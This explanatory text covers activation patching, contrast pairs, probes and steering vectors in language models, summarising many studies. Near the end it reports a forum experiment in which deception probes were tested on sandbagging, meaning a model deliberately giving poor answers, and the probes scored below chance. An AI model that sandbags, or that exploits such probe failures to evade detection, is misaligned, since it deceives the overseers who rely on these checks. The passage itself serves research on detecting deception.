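This method is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda note also goes by the names causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

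1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the logits.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the stored one from the same place in the clean run. The later layers then compute from the replacement.

If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied activation carried information about the landmark. The usual measure is the share of the original preference that the patch restores:

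recovery = (LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)) / (LD(clean) − LD(corrupted))

LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose it is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. Recovery is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6. A value of 0 means the patch left LD unchanged, and 1 means it restored LD to its clean value. A negative value means the copied activation pushed the model further towards "Rome".

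Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over the probability of "Paris", partly because probability can hide components that make the right answer less likely. If "Paris" has a probability of 1% in the corrupted run, a harmful component can lower it by at most one percentage point, but the logit difference has no lower limit. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, use the same formula with the logit of the clean answer alone. In their multiple-choice questions, a patch that raised the logits of all four letters equally would therefore count as recovery.

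Researchers usually repeat the third run for many layers and positions. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, did this on a small scale with Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. The prompts were "The hot dog was", which the model continues with food, and "The cold dog was", which it continues with an animal. Here the copying went the other way, from the cold-dog run into the hot-dog run, so a successful patch removes the food reading:

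| Patched word | Layer | What the continuation is about | Probability of a food word next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Food ("too spicy") | 0.16 |
| "hot" | 2 | Food ("too hot to eat") | 0.13 |
| "dog" | 2 | An animal ("panting heavily") | 0.00 |
| "dog" | 20 | Food ("too spicy") | 0.13 |
| "was" | 2 | Food (its price next to a hamburger's) | 0.16 |
| "was" | 12 | Food (cooking in an oven) | 0.06 |
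| "was" | 20 | An animal ("shivering") | 0.00 |

The probability of a food word is only 0.16 without a patch because the most likely next words, "too" and "more", are not food words. By layer 2, the model has copied the relevant information from "hot" to "dog", so patching "hot" from that layer on has little effect. The meaning is then represented at "dog" in the early layers and at "was" in the late ones, where it determines the next word. One pair in one model can only suggest this path, and Tuomi presents the patching as a qualitative trace.

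A patch without an effect is harder to interpret. Later layers can compensate for a patched component, as Tuomi warns, and some information has an effect only in combination with other information. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, is therefore too simple when it says that an unchanged output means the model encoded the relevant information elsewhere. Tuomi broke down the difference between the two dog prompts into directions for edibility, for being a pet and for temperature. At layer 20, moving the cold-dog run towards the hot-dog run along the edibility direction alone raised food's share of the combined probability of food and animal words from 0 to 0.03. The pet direction alone raised it to 0.01, but both together raised it to 0.98. A researcher who tested each direction separately would have dismissed both. The temperature direction had no effect,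 even though "hot" and "cold" are the only words that differ between the prompts.

### Why the prompts usually match token for token

The third run requires a matching position in each prompt. If the clean prompt has two extra tokens near the beginning, the tenth activations in the two runs belong to different words. The formula also requires a specific second answer, such as "Rome". Templates meet both conditions easily, so hand-designed prompts of equal length, like the sentences about Mary and John, became the standard material for patching.

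An older method avoids the search for a matching prompt by corrupting the original one. Meng and colleagues added random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, which keeps the length the same and removes most of the information about the subject. But such vectors never occur in ordinary text. Zhang and Nanda set the noise to three times the normal spread of the input vectors and compared this method with swapping in similar words of the same token length.

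For factual prompts, they assembled 145 pairs and restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL. Recovery peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, which seemed to show where the model retrieves the fact, but the peak hardly stood out with swapped words. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. A researcher could therefore reach different conclusions about where a fact is stored by changing how the second prompt was made.

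The sentences about Mary and John suggest a possible reason. One attention head in GPT-2 small's first layer attends from the repeated name to its first mention and marks the repetition, which helps the model choose the other name. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the repeated name, patching made this head appear harmful. Its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, probably because a first-layer head receives the noisy vector directly. When they instead replaced the repeated name with the other name, the heads that copy the answer kept their attention pattern and only exchanged the roles of the two names.

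Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping words gave a sharper peak than adding noise. With swapped words, patching one head at a time detected only one of the three main heads that copy the answer. They still recommend swapping words because it produces a corrupted prompt that the model could plausibly receive.

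Even a normal second prompt can be the wrong one for the research question. Wong and colleagues point out that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task under study. In their work on multiple-choice questions, they used one kind of corrupted prompt that changes the letter of the correct option, to study how the model finds the letter to write. They used another that changes the correct option's content, to study how the model decides which option is right. Their probes could read the position of the winning option soon after the last option, but could read its letter only close to the answer, which suggested that these are separate steps.

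### Letting a model edit the prompt

A real failure comes with one prompt and one wrong answer, but no second prompt to compare it with. In the Japanese itinerary example, Qwen3-0.6B used a comma even though the prompt banned them. Deleting the ban shortens the prompt and shifts every later token. Replacing "commas" with another single token, perhaps "numbers", would keep the positions, but both prompts would then contain a ban, so the comparison would cancel out anything the model does with bans in general.

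Names cause the same problem. When Tuomi compared what Phi-2 retrieves for real and invented inventors, "Nikola Tesla" and "Ludvig von Vogelkirche" differed in length by seven tokens. A second invented name, "Halvard Kessler", had the right length and gave the same result. A researcher can freely choose an invented name to fit, but has much less freedom in wording a long instruction.

A program can search for the partner instead. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, built one for text classifiers. In one of their examples, a letter tells Ann that the writer will meet her "at the train station", and the classifier answers that Ann will travel by train. The program changes the passage so that the writer will meet her "at your home on foot", and the answer changes to "on foot". The search works as follows:

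1. Take the classifier's second most probable label as the contrast label.
2. Use gradients to find the words that most influence the classifier, and mask some of them.
3. Give the masked text and the contrast label to a second model, the editor, which fills the gaps.
4. Run the classifier on the results. Adjust the number of masked words to find the smallest edit that produces the contrast label.

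The contrast label therefore came from the studied model's own probabilities, as a model-derived foil does. This made no difference for film reviews, which had only two labels, positive and negative. The classifiers were built on RoBERTa, but the words of the edit came from a version of Google's T5 that Ross and colleagues had trained to fill gaps in texts of the same kind, given the label.

| Task | Possible labels | Edits that produced the contrast label | Average size of edit, relative to the text |
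|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 100% | 17.3% |
| Newsgroup topics | 6 | 99.2% | 26.1% |
| Reading comprehension | 4 | 91.5% | 33.1% |

Masking words at random instead of by gradient gave larger edits on all three tasks and lowered the success rate on reading comprehension to 79.9%. Even the best edits are large for a contrast pair, since 17.3% of a 200-word review is about 35 words. The edits may also add or remove words, so the two versions often won't line up for patching. Ross and colleagues found the edited texts about as fluent as the originals, but they measured fluency with T5, which may favour wording that a T5 model produced.

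A researcher could adapt the idea to a language model and also take the edit from the model being studied. As the model reads a prompt, it computes next-token probabilities at every position, even where the prompt already contains the next token. After "The capital of", "France" may be almost as likely as "Australia". Substituting one likely token for another keeps the prompt the same length. However, these probabilities depend only on the preceding words, so a country name that fits after "The capital of" may clash with a later mention of Sydney. The researcher has to discard such cases and keep only edits that make the foil more likely than the target.

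Building a prompt pair for patching is easier when the words to be changed are the model's own. In Bigelow and colleagues' example, the model wrote a year before it named the British head of state, and either "2021" or "2024" was likely. If both versions then continue with "so the head of state is", the two texts up to that point form a prompt pair written by the model. The prompts have equal length if the two years have the same number of tokens. Patching activations between them can show how information about the year reaches the answer.

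### Keeping the response fixed

Keeping later words the same also lets us compare long answers. If a model answers two prompts freely, the answers soon differ in wording and length, and few positions correspond. Im, Oldfield and colleagues avoid this in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) by running the model on the same response after both prompts.

Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B were given posts in which people describe a moral conflict, and asked whether the author was in the wrong. One version of each prompt added the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." This suggestion reduced agreement with an online community's verdicts from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek. A keyword search followed by manual checks found that Gemma openly mentioned the suggestion in at least 4 of 500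 responses, and DeepSeek in 113.

Each model wrote one response with the suggestion and one without it. Im and colleagues then ran each response after both prompts and compared the next-token probabilities at each position. The pair is partly hand-designed and partly model-derived, because a researcher wrote the change to the prompt and the model wrote the response. Each response is on-policy only after the prompt that produced it. After the other prompt, the model is reading text it might not have written, so it helps to use both responses.

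To measure a patch, they calculated how much of the difference between the two sets of probabilities it removes:

recovery = 1 − D(other prompt, patched) / D(other prompt, unpatched)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between next-token distributions, averaged over the response. If it falls from 0.20 to 0.15, for example, recovery is 25%. Unlike the logit difference, this measure doesn't require a target or foil. Im and colleagues calculated it over the most likely tokens under either prompt, plus the token in the response. These tokens held nearly all the probability at most positions.

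The two prompts still differ in length, so Im and colleagues could not copy every activation across. They first trained a small network to alter the activations in the middle of the model so that the model's probabilities matched those under the other prompt. Training the network to reproduce the other run's activations instead worked much worse. Recovery fell from 47.8% to 20.4% for DeepSeek and could become negative for Gemma. A small distance between two runs' activations is therefore poor evidence that the runs will produce similar text.

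The network's most influential changes were often at the words of the final question and at "filler" tokens such as line breaks, indents and punctuation. Im and colleagues tested these positions with ordinary patching. The question, which comes after the suggestion, and the response are worded the same in both runs, so each of these positions has a counterpart in the other run.

Patching the filler tokens alone recovered 11.4% for Gemma, and patching the question alone recovered 11.3% for DeepSeek. Patching both recovered 16.2% for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. These patches recovered about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random tokens. That comparison would be a weak test if many of the random tokens came from the post, because the post precedes the suggestion. Its activations are therefore identical in both runs, and patching them has no effect.

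The result is good evidence that some of the suggestion's influence passes through tokens with little meaning of their own. But more than 80% of the difference remained after patching both groups, so most of the influence took other routes or needed changes in more places. Fixing the response also leaves out any influence through the model's choice of words, because the same words appear under both prompts and their effect cancels. In a free response, the suggestion may lead the model to write "the author overreacted", and those words then affect everything after them.

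### When the tokens themselves differ

A fixed response has the same token at each position in both runs, but the responses in a continuation pair contain different tokens. At the first position where they differ, the activation before the first layer is the input vector of "Canberra" in one run and of "Sydney" in the other. Patching it is the same as replacing the word, so a full recovery is not evidence about how the model works. In the next few layers, the difference between the activations can still come more from the words' identity than from anything the model has computed from them.

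Tuomi measured how large this effect can be using contrastive projection. This method subtracts one run's activation from the other's, then ranks every token in the vocabulary by the dot product of its output vector with the difference. For a single activation in the middle layers of Phi-2, the top words are common ones such as "not" and "more", whether or not the prompt is about a hot dog. When the other run's activation is subtracted from the hot-dog run's, the top words include "delicious" and "flavor".

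In one test, the prompts described an afternoon spent either reading a novel or watching a lecture, and ended with the person finding it extremely "boring" or "dull". Tuomi read the difference between novel and lecture at that last word:

| Last words | Top words for the novel at layer 20 | Top words for the lecture at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| "dull" in both prompts | literary, satir, novels | lectures, presenter, students |
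| "dull" for the novel, "boring" for the lecture | ers, er, ively | iosis, clip, cone |

"Boring" and "dull" mean almost the same here, but swapping one for the other produced word endings that obscured the subject of the comparison. At layer 1, the difference vector had a length of about 30 when the last words differed and only 3 to 5 when they matched. Words related to the novel and the lecture appeared clearly only in the last few layers. Choosing a synonym as the foil therefore doesn't remove the problem.

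The difference between two runs' activations also depends on whether the model expects the same next word in both. At "Japan" in "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", it expects "is" both times, and the difference in the late layers gives words about places on one side, such as "city", and words about money on the other, such as "denomination". One token later, at "is", the expected words differ, and the difference gives "Tokyo" and "London" on one side and "yen" and "dollar" on the other. Both readings are useful, but at "is" the answers the model is about to give obscure the relation it is using.

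Tuomi used only hand-designed prompt pairs, mostly in Phi-2. The same rules should apply to continuation pairs, because every activation starts as its token's vector, whether a person or the model wrote the text. To compare "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which" with the version that says "Sydney", a researcher would skip the city and read the activations at "which", after checking that the model predicts similar next words there. If two natural continuations share no such point, the researcher can cut them off and append the same short text to both. The added text has to fit both continuations, or it creates another kind of abnormal input.

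Activations at matching tokens can still contain information about the earlier word, since attention can carry "Sydney" forward to "which". Tuomi reduced this effect by comparing "hot dog" with cold, angry, old, pet and stray dogs in turn and averaging the differences. Averaging keeps what the differences have in common, while effects specific to each alternative tend to cancel. In Pythia-1.4B, it moved the highest-ranked food word at "dog" from rank 17 to rank 3. The likely alternatives at a fork could be used in the same way.

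The words in such a reading are specific to one network. Tuomi compared five copies of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random starting values, and their top ten words for the same contrast hardly overlapped. In every copy, though, the difference favoured words for the intended side over words for the opposite side. A researcher should therefore check the reading against words chosen in advance instead of interpreting whichever words rank highest.

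Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, test more directly whether a reading depends on a single token. They place a concept such as "black hole" in a fixed prompt, follow it with a neutral sentence about the capital of France, and read the activations at that sentence, where the tokens are the same for every concept. They subtract the average for each position to get the concept's direction, then compare it with the activations from a prompt that only hints at the concept.

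For the control, Gong and colleagues used 37 pairs of concepts that share a first token, such as "black hole" and "black coffee". A method that detects only this token cannot separate the two concepts, so it scores zero. They gave the model one prompt hinting at each concept and counted a pair as correct only if the result favoured the hinted concept for both prompts. Their method separated 19 to 26 of the pairs, depending on the model. When they assigned the directions to the wrong concepts in the three smaller models, it separated only four to six.

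Some of this success could come from the later tokens of each concept, which still differ. In the two largest models, averaging the directions of a concept's separate tokens also separated 14 of the 26 pairs that the full method got right in Qwen3.6-27B, and 17 of 25 in Llama-3.3-70B. These counts leave out any pairs that only the average would have separated, so they don't give its full score.

Another of their tests changes the tokens but keeps the meaning. They split 500 ordinary words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and checked whether the resulting direction was closest to the original word's direction. This held in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases across five models, compared with at most 66.8% when they used only the fragments' directions.

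## Training probes and steering vectors on pairs of continuations

Tuomi averaged over several kinds of dog to remove what was specific to each. Researchers who want to detect or change a whole type of behaviour, such as giving false answers or flattering the user, average over hundreds of pairs to get one direction in the activations. These are usually continuation pairs, each with one question and two answers. The direction can be used as a probe, to score a new text from its activation, or as a steering vector, to change what the model writes.

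### From many pairs to one direction

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Collect prompts with two continuations each, and label the one that shows the behaviour positive and the other negative.
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations at one layer.
3. Choose the token positions to read. If there is more than one, average their activations into a single vector for each text.
4. Subtract the negative vector from the positive one in each pair, and average the differences over all pairs.
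5. Test the direction on pairs that played no part in the first four steps.

For N pairs with prompt x, positive continuation y+ and negative continuation y−, the mean difference is

v = (1/N) Σ ( h(x, y+) − h(x, y−) )

where h is the activation from steps 2 and 3. In an invented example, each activation has only two numbers. The first depends on the behaviour, and the second on whether the answer is the letter "A" or "B".

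| Positive answer | Positive activation | Negative activation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 2) | (1, −2) | (2, 4) |
| B | (4, −1) | (2, 3) | (2, −4) |
| A | (2, 3) | (1, −1) | (1, 4) |
| B | (5, −2) | (2, 2) | (3, −4) |
| Average | (3.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | (2, 0) |

Each letter is the positive answer twice, so the letters cancel and v is (2, 0). A text's score is the dot product of its activation with v. The positive texts score 6, 8, 4 and 10, and the negative ones score 2, 4, 2 and 4. The positive text scores higher than the negative one in every pair, but a fixed threshold of 5, halfway between the two averages, misclassifies the positive text that scores 4. Classifying single texts is harder than comparing the two texts in a pair, so a result on one task doesn't establish the same result on the other.

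Suppose a held-out pair has a positive answer "B" at (3.5, −1) and a negative answer "A" at (1.5, 3). They score 7 and 3, which is the correct order. If "A" had always been the positive answer in training, the second number in every difference would have been 4, and v would be (2, 4). The same pair would then score 3 and 15, which is the wrong order. The test shows the mistake only because the positive answer in the held-out pair is "B".

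To steer the model, a researcher adds λv to its activations while it runs, where v is the steering vector and λ sets the strength. With v = (2, 0) and λ = 0.5, the activation (1, −2) becomes (2, −2). A negative λ suppresses the behaviour.

The best direction for scoring texts can differ from the best one to add to activations. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, distinguish the direction that separates two groups from the direction that leads from one to the other. Suppose that positive activations have the form (1 + s, s) and negative ones (−1 + s, s), where s varies from text to text. Adding (2, 0) turns a negative activation into its positive partner. If s varies widely, the first number alone separates the groups badly. Subtracting the second number from the first removes s and gives exactly 1 for every positive text and −1 for every negative one.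 The mean difference gives the direction to add, whereas logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, fits a direction that separates the groups.

### Answer letters

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises two closely related existing methods. Activation addition takes the difference between the activations of two prompts and adds it at one token position. Contrastive activation addition averages this difference over many pairs of prompts and adds the result at every position as the model generates text.

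In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive activation addition on 40 datasets, most of them about a model's opinions, personality or attitude to risk. Each prompt contains a question and two options, marked "(A)" and "(B)". They used the two letters as the continuations and took the activation at the letter. Both options come from the dataset, so the pairs are hand-designed.

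Tan, Chanin and colleagues randomise which letter is positive so that the identity of "A" and "B" cancels out, as in the example above. When a dataset's options are "Yes" and "No", they randomise those too.

They train on continuation pairs but measure the effect on a token pair, as the logit difference between the positive and negative letters. They calculate this difference at seven steering strengths λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a straight line, whose slope they call "steerability". A slope of 2 means each unit increase in λ raises the logit difference by 2, while a negative slope means the vector has the opposite of the intended effect.

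### Yes and no without labels

Contrast-consistent search finds a direction without using labels for which answers are correct. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They answer each question with both "Yes" and "No", record the two activations and train a probe to estimate from each activation the probability that the answer is true. They also subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the word.

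The training objective has two terms. The consistency term is (p(yes) + p(no) − 1)², which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. It is also zero if every probability is 0.5, so a confidence term penalises probabilities far from both 0 and 1. In the version that Schouten and Bloem use, this term is the square of the smallest distance from either probability to 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 then give a total of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Replacing every p with 1 − p changes neither term, so the objective doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", but a few labelled examples can.

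Much simpler methods do nearly as well as contrast-consistent search on the same pairs. Principal component analysis looks for the direction along which the differences between the pairs vary most. On the original tests, it averaged 69.2% accuracy and a related method, linear discriminant analysis, averaged 69.8%, compared with 71.2% for contrast-consistent search. If half the statements are true, guessing would give about 50%, so the simpler methods kept about 91% and 93% of the improvement over guessing. This suggests that most of the improvement comes from the pairs rather than from the method applied to them.

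The reason lies in what the variance of a difference measures. If a direction gives the "Yes" text a score of a and the "No" text a score of b, and both scores average zero, the variance of a − b is the average of

a² + b² − 2ab

The squares are large when the scores are extreme, which corresponds to confidence. The last term is large when the scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Principal component analysis therefore rewards roughly the same properties as the two training terms.

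The first principal component captures truth only if truth is the largest difference at the chosen position. With Llama-2-7b, Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the answer or at the full stop after it. At the answer, the first principal component matched the accuracy of contrast-consistent search to within about a point on five datasets. At the full stop, its accuracy fell to between 51% and 56% on three of them, while contrast-consistent search still reached 92% to 98%.

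Reading the activations one token later did not generally remove the information. On six of nine datasets, the average accuracy of contrast-consistent search differed by at most three points between the two positions. This supports comparing activations where both texts have the same token, as long as the method doesn't simply take the largest difference.

### The most prominent difference

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, object that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent, which may not be knowledge. They prove that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency requirement. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 if the question mentions a city and 0 if it doesn't, and do the reverse for the "No" text. The two probabilities are always confident and add up to one, so the training objective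 is zero even though the probe doesn't track truth. They also found settings in which the trained classifiers predicted another prominent feature rather than knowledge. They expect later unsupervised methods to have similar trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

Schouten and Bloem's experiments support the idea that prominence matters. The confidence term favours directions along which the activations vary widely. On five datasets, a probe trained with this term alone reached 81% to 100% accuracy, while one trained with the consistency term alone reached only 60% to 70%. On some other datasets, the result depended on the random starting values. For SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy at the answer averaged 71% over 30 starts, with a standard deviation of 14 points. Schouten and Bloem attribute such cases to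 pairs that fail to isolate a single feature, so a better training procedure alone would not fix them.

Labels don't remove the problem, because the positive side may differ from the negative side in more than one way. When the pairs are answers to questions, the model's own preference is a likely second difference. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, call the total probability of all the continuations that lead to an answer its "basin mass". They trained probes on two sets of pairs of correct and wrong answers, always labelling the correct one positive. The model strongly preferred the correct answers in one set and the wrong answers in the other.

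Both probes were tested on the same new questions. Across four models and three datasets, the first probe always did better than choosing the answer whose tokens had the highest average log probability, and the second always did worse. The labels had the same meaning in both sets, so the probes must have picked up the model's preference, or something closely tied to it.

Yu and colleagues also trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, labelled only by which one the model preferred. With Qwen2.5-7B, such a probe chose the correct answer to 78.0% of the science questions in ARC-Challenge, compared with 50.0% for the baseline. The result is less surprising if the model usually prefers the correct answer, because a probe that ranks answers by preference will then usually choose correctly. The experiments also don't rule out that the preference itself comes from a representation of correctness.

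The results still matter for model-derived pairs, because the probabilities of the two sides are known. A researcher can balance them in the same way as the letters, so that the positive side is the likelier one in about half the pairs. Choosing only near ties would also remove the imbalance but may leave a weaker signal. Yu and colleagues trained probes to predict the model's preference. For Qwen2.5-7B, pairs with small probability gaps led to 55.5% accuracy, and pairs with large gaps to 79.4%. Part of this difference may come from wrong labels, since it is easy to misjudge which of two nearly equal answers the model prefers.

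### Sorting the model's own responses

The simplest way to get model-derived continuations is to sample many responses to a prompt, then sort them. If the prompt is a question with a known answer, a program can separate correct responses from incorrect ones. For qualities such as helpfulness, a judge has to rank the responses.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Model Steering*, describe a method of this kind called SIMS:

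1. The model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A judge compares them, and the preferred responses form the positive set and the others the negative set.
3. A program uses the activations of both sets to learn how to steer the model.
4. The steered model writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

Zhu and colleagues' main experiments use PairRM, a separate model trained to rank responses, as the judge, although they present SIMS as free of external supervision. Only the SIMS-PR variant has the model rank its own responses. The third step rotates and reflects activations, whereas the mean-difference method adds one fixed vector.

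They compared steered versions of Llama 3 8B with GPT-4 Turbo and had GPT-4o choose the better response. The table gives the percentage of wins after a correction for length:

| Method | Responses of up to 128 tokens | Responses of up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.86 | 20.63 |
| Steering with an existing set of ranked responses | 18.36 | 22.86 |
| SIMS | 20.06 | 26.35 |

SIMS gained about 17 points over the unsteered model with the short, 128-token limit used in most of the experiments, but less than six with the long limit. The longer limit alone improved the unsteered model by almost 18 points, so much of the benefit of SIMS at 128 tokens may come from fitting a usable answer within the limit. SIMS-PR reached 26.91 with the long limit, so replacing the external judge with the model's own ranking did not hurt performance here.

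In another test, Zhu and colleagues assigned responses to the two sets at random, and with 500 samples the score still rose from 2.86 to 6.03. Under the mean-difference formula, random labels would make the average difference shrink towards zero as the number of pairs grows, so this gain can't come from the contrast between better and worse responses. A random-label control is easy to run and shows how much of an effect comes from intervening at all.

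Sampling gives useful pairs only if the responses vary enough. SIMS hardly worked on a one-billion-parameter model, whose short and repetitive responses gave the judge little to sort. Sampling more responses also helps, and going from two to ten per prompt increased the short-limit score from 14.21 to 20.16.

Researchers can also use instructions to make a model's responses differ. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) has the target model answer each user prompt under two opposite system prompts, one aligned and one malicious. As in Im and colleagues' study, each response is on-policy only under its own prompt, so the malicious response may not be likely under ordinary instructions.

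### Rewriting responses with a stronger model

A model that never explains things like an expert will not produce an expert explanation however often a researcher samples. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, therefore have a stronger model exaggerate the contrast:

1. The target model, for instance Qwen3-4B, solves a problem. The researchers keep only correct solutions and allow up to five attempts.
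2. Claude rewrites the solution in two opposite ways, for example once for experts and once for beginners.
3. Filters discard rewrites that don't show the intended quality strongly enough. In most tasks, both rewrites must also keep the correct answer.
4. The target model reads both rewrites after the original prompt, and the mean difference between their activations gives a vector for each layer.
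5. The researchers try the vectors from different layers and keep the one that works best.

Each behaviour has 200 pairs. For expertise, an evaluator scores the style from 0 to 100, and the expert version must score at least 70. The published limit for the beginner version is 30 in one place and 20 in another.

These pairs are only partly model-derived, because the content starts with the target model but Claude writes the final wording. Claude writes both sides, so features of its style that appear in both cancel in the subtraction, while features that vary with the instruction remain. For example, a beginner's version explains every small step and will usually be longer, so the expertise vector may partly represent brevity.

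Zhang and colleagues use the vector during reinforcement learning. The model writes responses with the vector applied at several strengths, such as −0.3, 0 and 0.3, and training rewards answers that are correct and show more of the wanted behaviour. The model then learns to behave that way without the vector. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, this gave an expertise score of 64.3, compared with 45.0 for training directly on Claude's texts. This result suggests that the pairs are more useful for steering than for imitation, but the experiment didn't compare vectors made from rewritten pairs with vectors made from sampled ones.

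### Steering while the answer is still open

The token at which a researcher adds a steering vector may matter as much as the pairs used to train it. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, asked whether reasoning models represent the other paths they could take. They found a clear correlation between a model's uncertainty at a token and how easily they could steer the model at that token.

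Zur and colleagues estimated the possible outcomes by resampling, as in the search for forking tokens. They used linear probes to predict those outcomes from the activations, and they steered with mean-difference vectors. A steering vector should have more effect before a model's answer is settled than after.

Some correlation of this kind follows from the arithmetic of probabilities. Suppose a vector always adds 1 to the logit difference between two answers. It would raise the first answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but from 0.95 to only 0.98. To show that the model is also easier to steer at forks, a researcher would have to find a larger change in the logit difference there.

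Yu and colleagues provide separate evidence that activations contain information about the alternatives. For each question, they calculated the probability that two sampled responses give the same answer:

C = Σ m(a)²

where m(a) is the total probability of answer a. Two answers at 0.5 each give C = 0.5, and answers at 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.82. A linear probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Given two new school mathematics problems from GSM8K, it identified the one with the higher C in 75% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. On questions about social bias and safety, the figures ranged from 63% to 74%. The probe thus detects how settled the answer is, though not which alternatives remain. It could help a researcher decide which prompts are worth the cost of resampling.

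### Whole-text labels and pooling

A label such as "incorrect" or "deceptive" usually applies to a whole response, even if only a few tokens made it so. Suppose the activations for two responses differ by 2 at 10 of 200 tokens and nowhere else. The average difference is then 0.1, half of what a slight difference in style would produce if it added 0.2 at every token. This dilution is especially likely when responses are sorted by outcome, because a wrong solution may be sound until its last line.

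Pooling combines the activations of several tokens into one vector. Averaging over the full response gives every token the same weight, so a long explanation can outweigh the answer. Using only the last few tokens avoids this, but the result then depends on how the response ends. If two continuations share a prefix, including it in the average only dilutes the difference between them, so pooling should start where the texts diverge.

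An experiment posted on an online forum in September 2026 shows how much the rule can matter. A researcher trained probes to recognise deception in role-playing dialogues, then tested them on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives poor answers. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance. Across five models, the probes' AUROC was between 0.157 and 0.273, so they tended to rank honest responses above deceptive ones.

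To find out whether format was involved, the researcher replaced each test response with a fixed sentence that stated only the chosen answer. They trained one probe on full-response averages and another on averages over the last four tokens, and tested both on 912 responses with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Pooling | Original response | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
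| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same template change improved one score and worsened the other. The two changes in score differed by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448).

The researcher later found an error in the training data. Some responses should have continued a reply the assistant had already begun, but the code started a new message instead. After the correction, the full-response score still rose, from 0.218 to 0.419, and the four-token score still fell, from 0.570 to 0.376. The gap between the changes became 0.395, so the error does not explain the pattern.

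The cause remains unclear. The fixed sentence removed both the format and the reasoning that had justified the labels, and it always put the answer near the end. Each pooling rule also had its own probe. Both probes scored below 0.5 on the fixed sentences, so detection failed under both rules. The source dataset of a question was enough on its own to score 0.946, and the probes may have used that clue. The experiment covers only one model, but it is a good reason to report the pooling rule with every result and to try at least one other rule.

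Training and steering can also use different kinds of activations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* trains its classifier on averages over whole responses but steers the activation of each token. Individual tokens vary more than averages do, so a boundary that separates the averages may not separate the tokens well. A researcher can check this by plotting the averages and the individual tokens along the same direction before using the vector.

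### What predicts an unreliable vector

A steering vector can have the intended effect on average and still fail on many individual prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues measured steerability separately for each question and found that it varied widely within every dataset. On several datasets, the vector pushed the model in the wrong direction for almost half of the questions.

The letters explain part of this variation, even though the training pairs were balanced. Some datasets were easier to steer when "A" was the positive answer and others when it was "B", and "Yes" was generally easier than "No". Balancing removes the letters from the average difference, but the model can still respond differently to the vector under each letter, so researchers should report results for each letter separately.

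The vectors usually worked less well when Tan, Chanin and colleagues added instructions to the prompt. They carried over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instructions. This is a problem because people mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for signs of unreliable steering in the training activations, using contrastive activation addition with Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of the same type. Steering was more reliable when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. In the four-pair example, the letters' effects cancel in the average, but they shift each difference up or down. No single difference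 points along v, and their average similarity to v is only 0.43.

Braun's second predictor was how well the positive and negative activations separate along the vector. He also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly, and a dataset that was hard to steer with one type of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others. Rewording the prompts is therefore unlikely to help when a behaviour is hard to steer.

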